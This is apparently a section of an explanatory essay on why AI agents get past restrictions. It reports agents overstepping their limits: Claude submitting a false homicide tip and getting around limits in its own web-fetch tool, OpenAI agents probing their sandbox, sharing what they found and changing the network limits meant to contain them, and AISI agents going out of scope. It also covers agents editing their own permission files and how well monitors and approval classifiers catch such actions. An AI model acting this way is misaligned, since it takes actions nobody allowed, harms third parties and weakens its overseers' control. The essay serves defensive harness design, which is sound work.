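### Restrictions treated as obstacles

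In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases from its tests and everyday internal use, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server that had a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal.

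Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic classifies most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". An ordinary program usually reports an error and stops when it is refused, whereas an agent reads the refusal and tries something else, which is often why people want an agent.

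In the best-known case, no restriction covered what the model did. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police, which the model used to submit a false tip. Its instructions were never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, almost twelve weeks later.

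Saltzer and Schroeder warned that lists of prohibitions have this weakness. A short list of permitted actions, such as opening pages and following links, would have blocked the tip even if nobody had anticipated police forms. It would also have blocked many useful tasks, because websites use forms for searches and bookings too.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is also changing how it trains its models to make the behavior less frequent. Removing internet access works regardless of the model's tendencies. Training can't guarantee the same result, but it can help with agents that need the web.

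Several of these failures began with a task that the agent couldn't finish. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model in OpenAI's tests had ever solved, and its creators believe that some of the benchmark's tasks are impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their improvised messages. At AISI, a mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe that they could succeed only by going out of scope. Agents with correct instructions sometimes went out of scope too, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior.

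It therefore seems sensible to give an agent a permitted way to give up. The invoice agent could have a tool that hands a problem invoice to the owner, and the harness could mention the tool whenever it refuses a payment. The ActPlane experiment gives this idea some support, since agents complied far more often when a refusal explained how to comply. But that experiment involved ordinary coding rules, and agents under pressure to solve an impossible task may behave differently.

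### Control settings within the agent's reach

Since 2025, the makers of several coding agents have fixed flaws that let an agent change its own permissions. A coding agent is normally allowed to edit a project's files, and some harnesses kept their settings among those files. A single edit to the settings, perhaps prompted by a planted instruction, could then weaken every later check.

The fix is to make those files read-only to the agent, as Codex does with its `.codex` folder. The operating system should enforce the restriction, because a check on the file-editing tool alone would miss a shell command that writes to the same file. Loading the settings only at startup is a weaker protection, since an edit could still take effect at the next startup.

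Developers can easily protect too few files. If a settings file configures the harness to run a script before each payment, anyone who can edit the script can change the check without touching the settings. The building firm would need to protect the rule table, any scripts it uses and the payee list that the rules use.

The same problem occurred on a larger scale in OpenAI's incident, where agents could change the settings of a component that helped contain them once they had administrator rights over the package service. OpenAI is now adding technical controls to stop agents' workloads, and any service an agent takes over, from changing their own network limits.

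Alhindi's seL4 design is stricter, because nothing can change a permission while the system runs. The firm would have to rebuild and restart the system to give an agent a new tool. The build produces a complete list of what each part of the system may access. For a team of five agents, this list was 60,207 lines long, so in practice only a program could check it.

### What greater ability changes

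A more capable model is no better at getting past a correct boundary and can't use a power that the harness never gave it, but it is more likely to get past flawed enforcement code.

Suppose a boundary has a flaw, and in each run an agent has probability $q$ of finding and using it. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ runs gets through is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If $q$, the chance that a single run breaches the boundary, is one in 10,000, a thousand runs have about a 10% chance of at least one breach. If a better model raises $q$ to one in 100, that chance rises above 99.99%. A boundary with no flaw has $q = 0$ for every model. Flawed code may therefore appear sound for years and then fail soon after a model upgrade, even though nobody has changed the code.

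The formula probably understates the danger in a case like OpenAI's, because the agents shared what they found. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the exchange of messages.

Greater ability also makes old permissions more dangerous. AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. If the building firm upgrades the model behind its invoice agent, it should review the agent's permissions even if the rules haven't changed. Permission to email anyone becomes riskier once the model can write a convincing request to the bookkeeper.

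These incidents depended on the models' training, instructions and harness as well as their ability. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for probing its surroundings, and that the probing became more common during one of its training runs. In preliminary experiments with the harness and standing instructions from Codex, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its level in the research setup. That reduction is worthwhile, but a firm with millions of runs would still need a boundary that holds when the model misbehaves.

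Enforcement code outside AI companies will probably come under similar strain. OpenAI warns that attackers may soon direct groups of agents like these on purpose. Such groups could find weaknesses faster than people, try several routes at once and combine flaws that look minor individually.

The same ability helps defenders. Hugging Face used open-source models to investigate the break-in. OpenAI used its own models to search key parts of its infrastructure for vulnerabilities. Its models also found more flaws in the package service, which OpenAI reported to the vendor.

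Small components are the easiest to defend. The building firm could have a model examine every line of a short payment checker, fix any flaws it finds and then leave the code unchanged. A large network changes all the time, and OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a gap, so it recommends testing important limits continuously.

### What case reports leave out

Nobody publishes an incident report when a boundary holds. These cases therefore show that each kind of failure can happen, but not which kind is most common or how code compares with an approval classifier.

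AISI does give a total of 10 out of 122, or about 8%. That isn't an estimate for ordinary use, since the agents had a hard task, open internet access and no filters against cyberattacks. AISI can't say how likely such behavior is in other settings. OpenAI's agents also ran without the approval classifier it offers in Codex. When OpenAI later ran the classifier on records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew those runs had gone wrong, and it didn't report how many harmless actions the classifier would have flagged.

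Even a determined search can miss failures. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts isn't a failure rate, because the model probably had no chance to reach the internet in many of those sessions.

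Few organizations could search on that scale, and many wouldn't publish what they found. Public cases are also likely to be the conspicuous ones, such as the loss of a database. A building firm might never notice that it had paid a supplier $60 too much.

The firm can collect better evidence about its own boundary. Code can log every call it allows or refuses, and the owner can compare a sample of payments with the original orders. The owner could also send the agent a fake change-of-bank notice every month and check whether the payee list changes. OpenAI is adding automated tests of this kind to check regularly that its controls still work.
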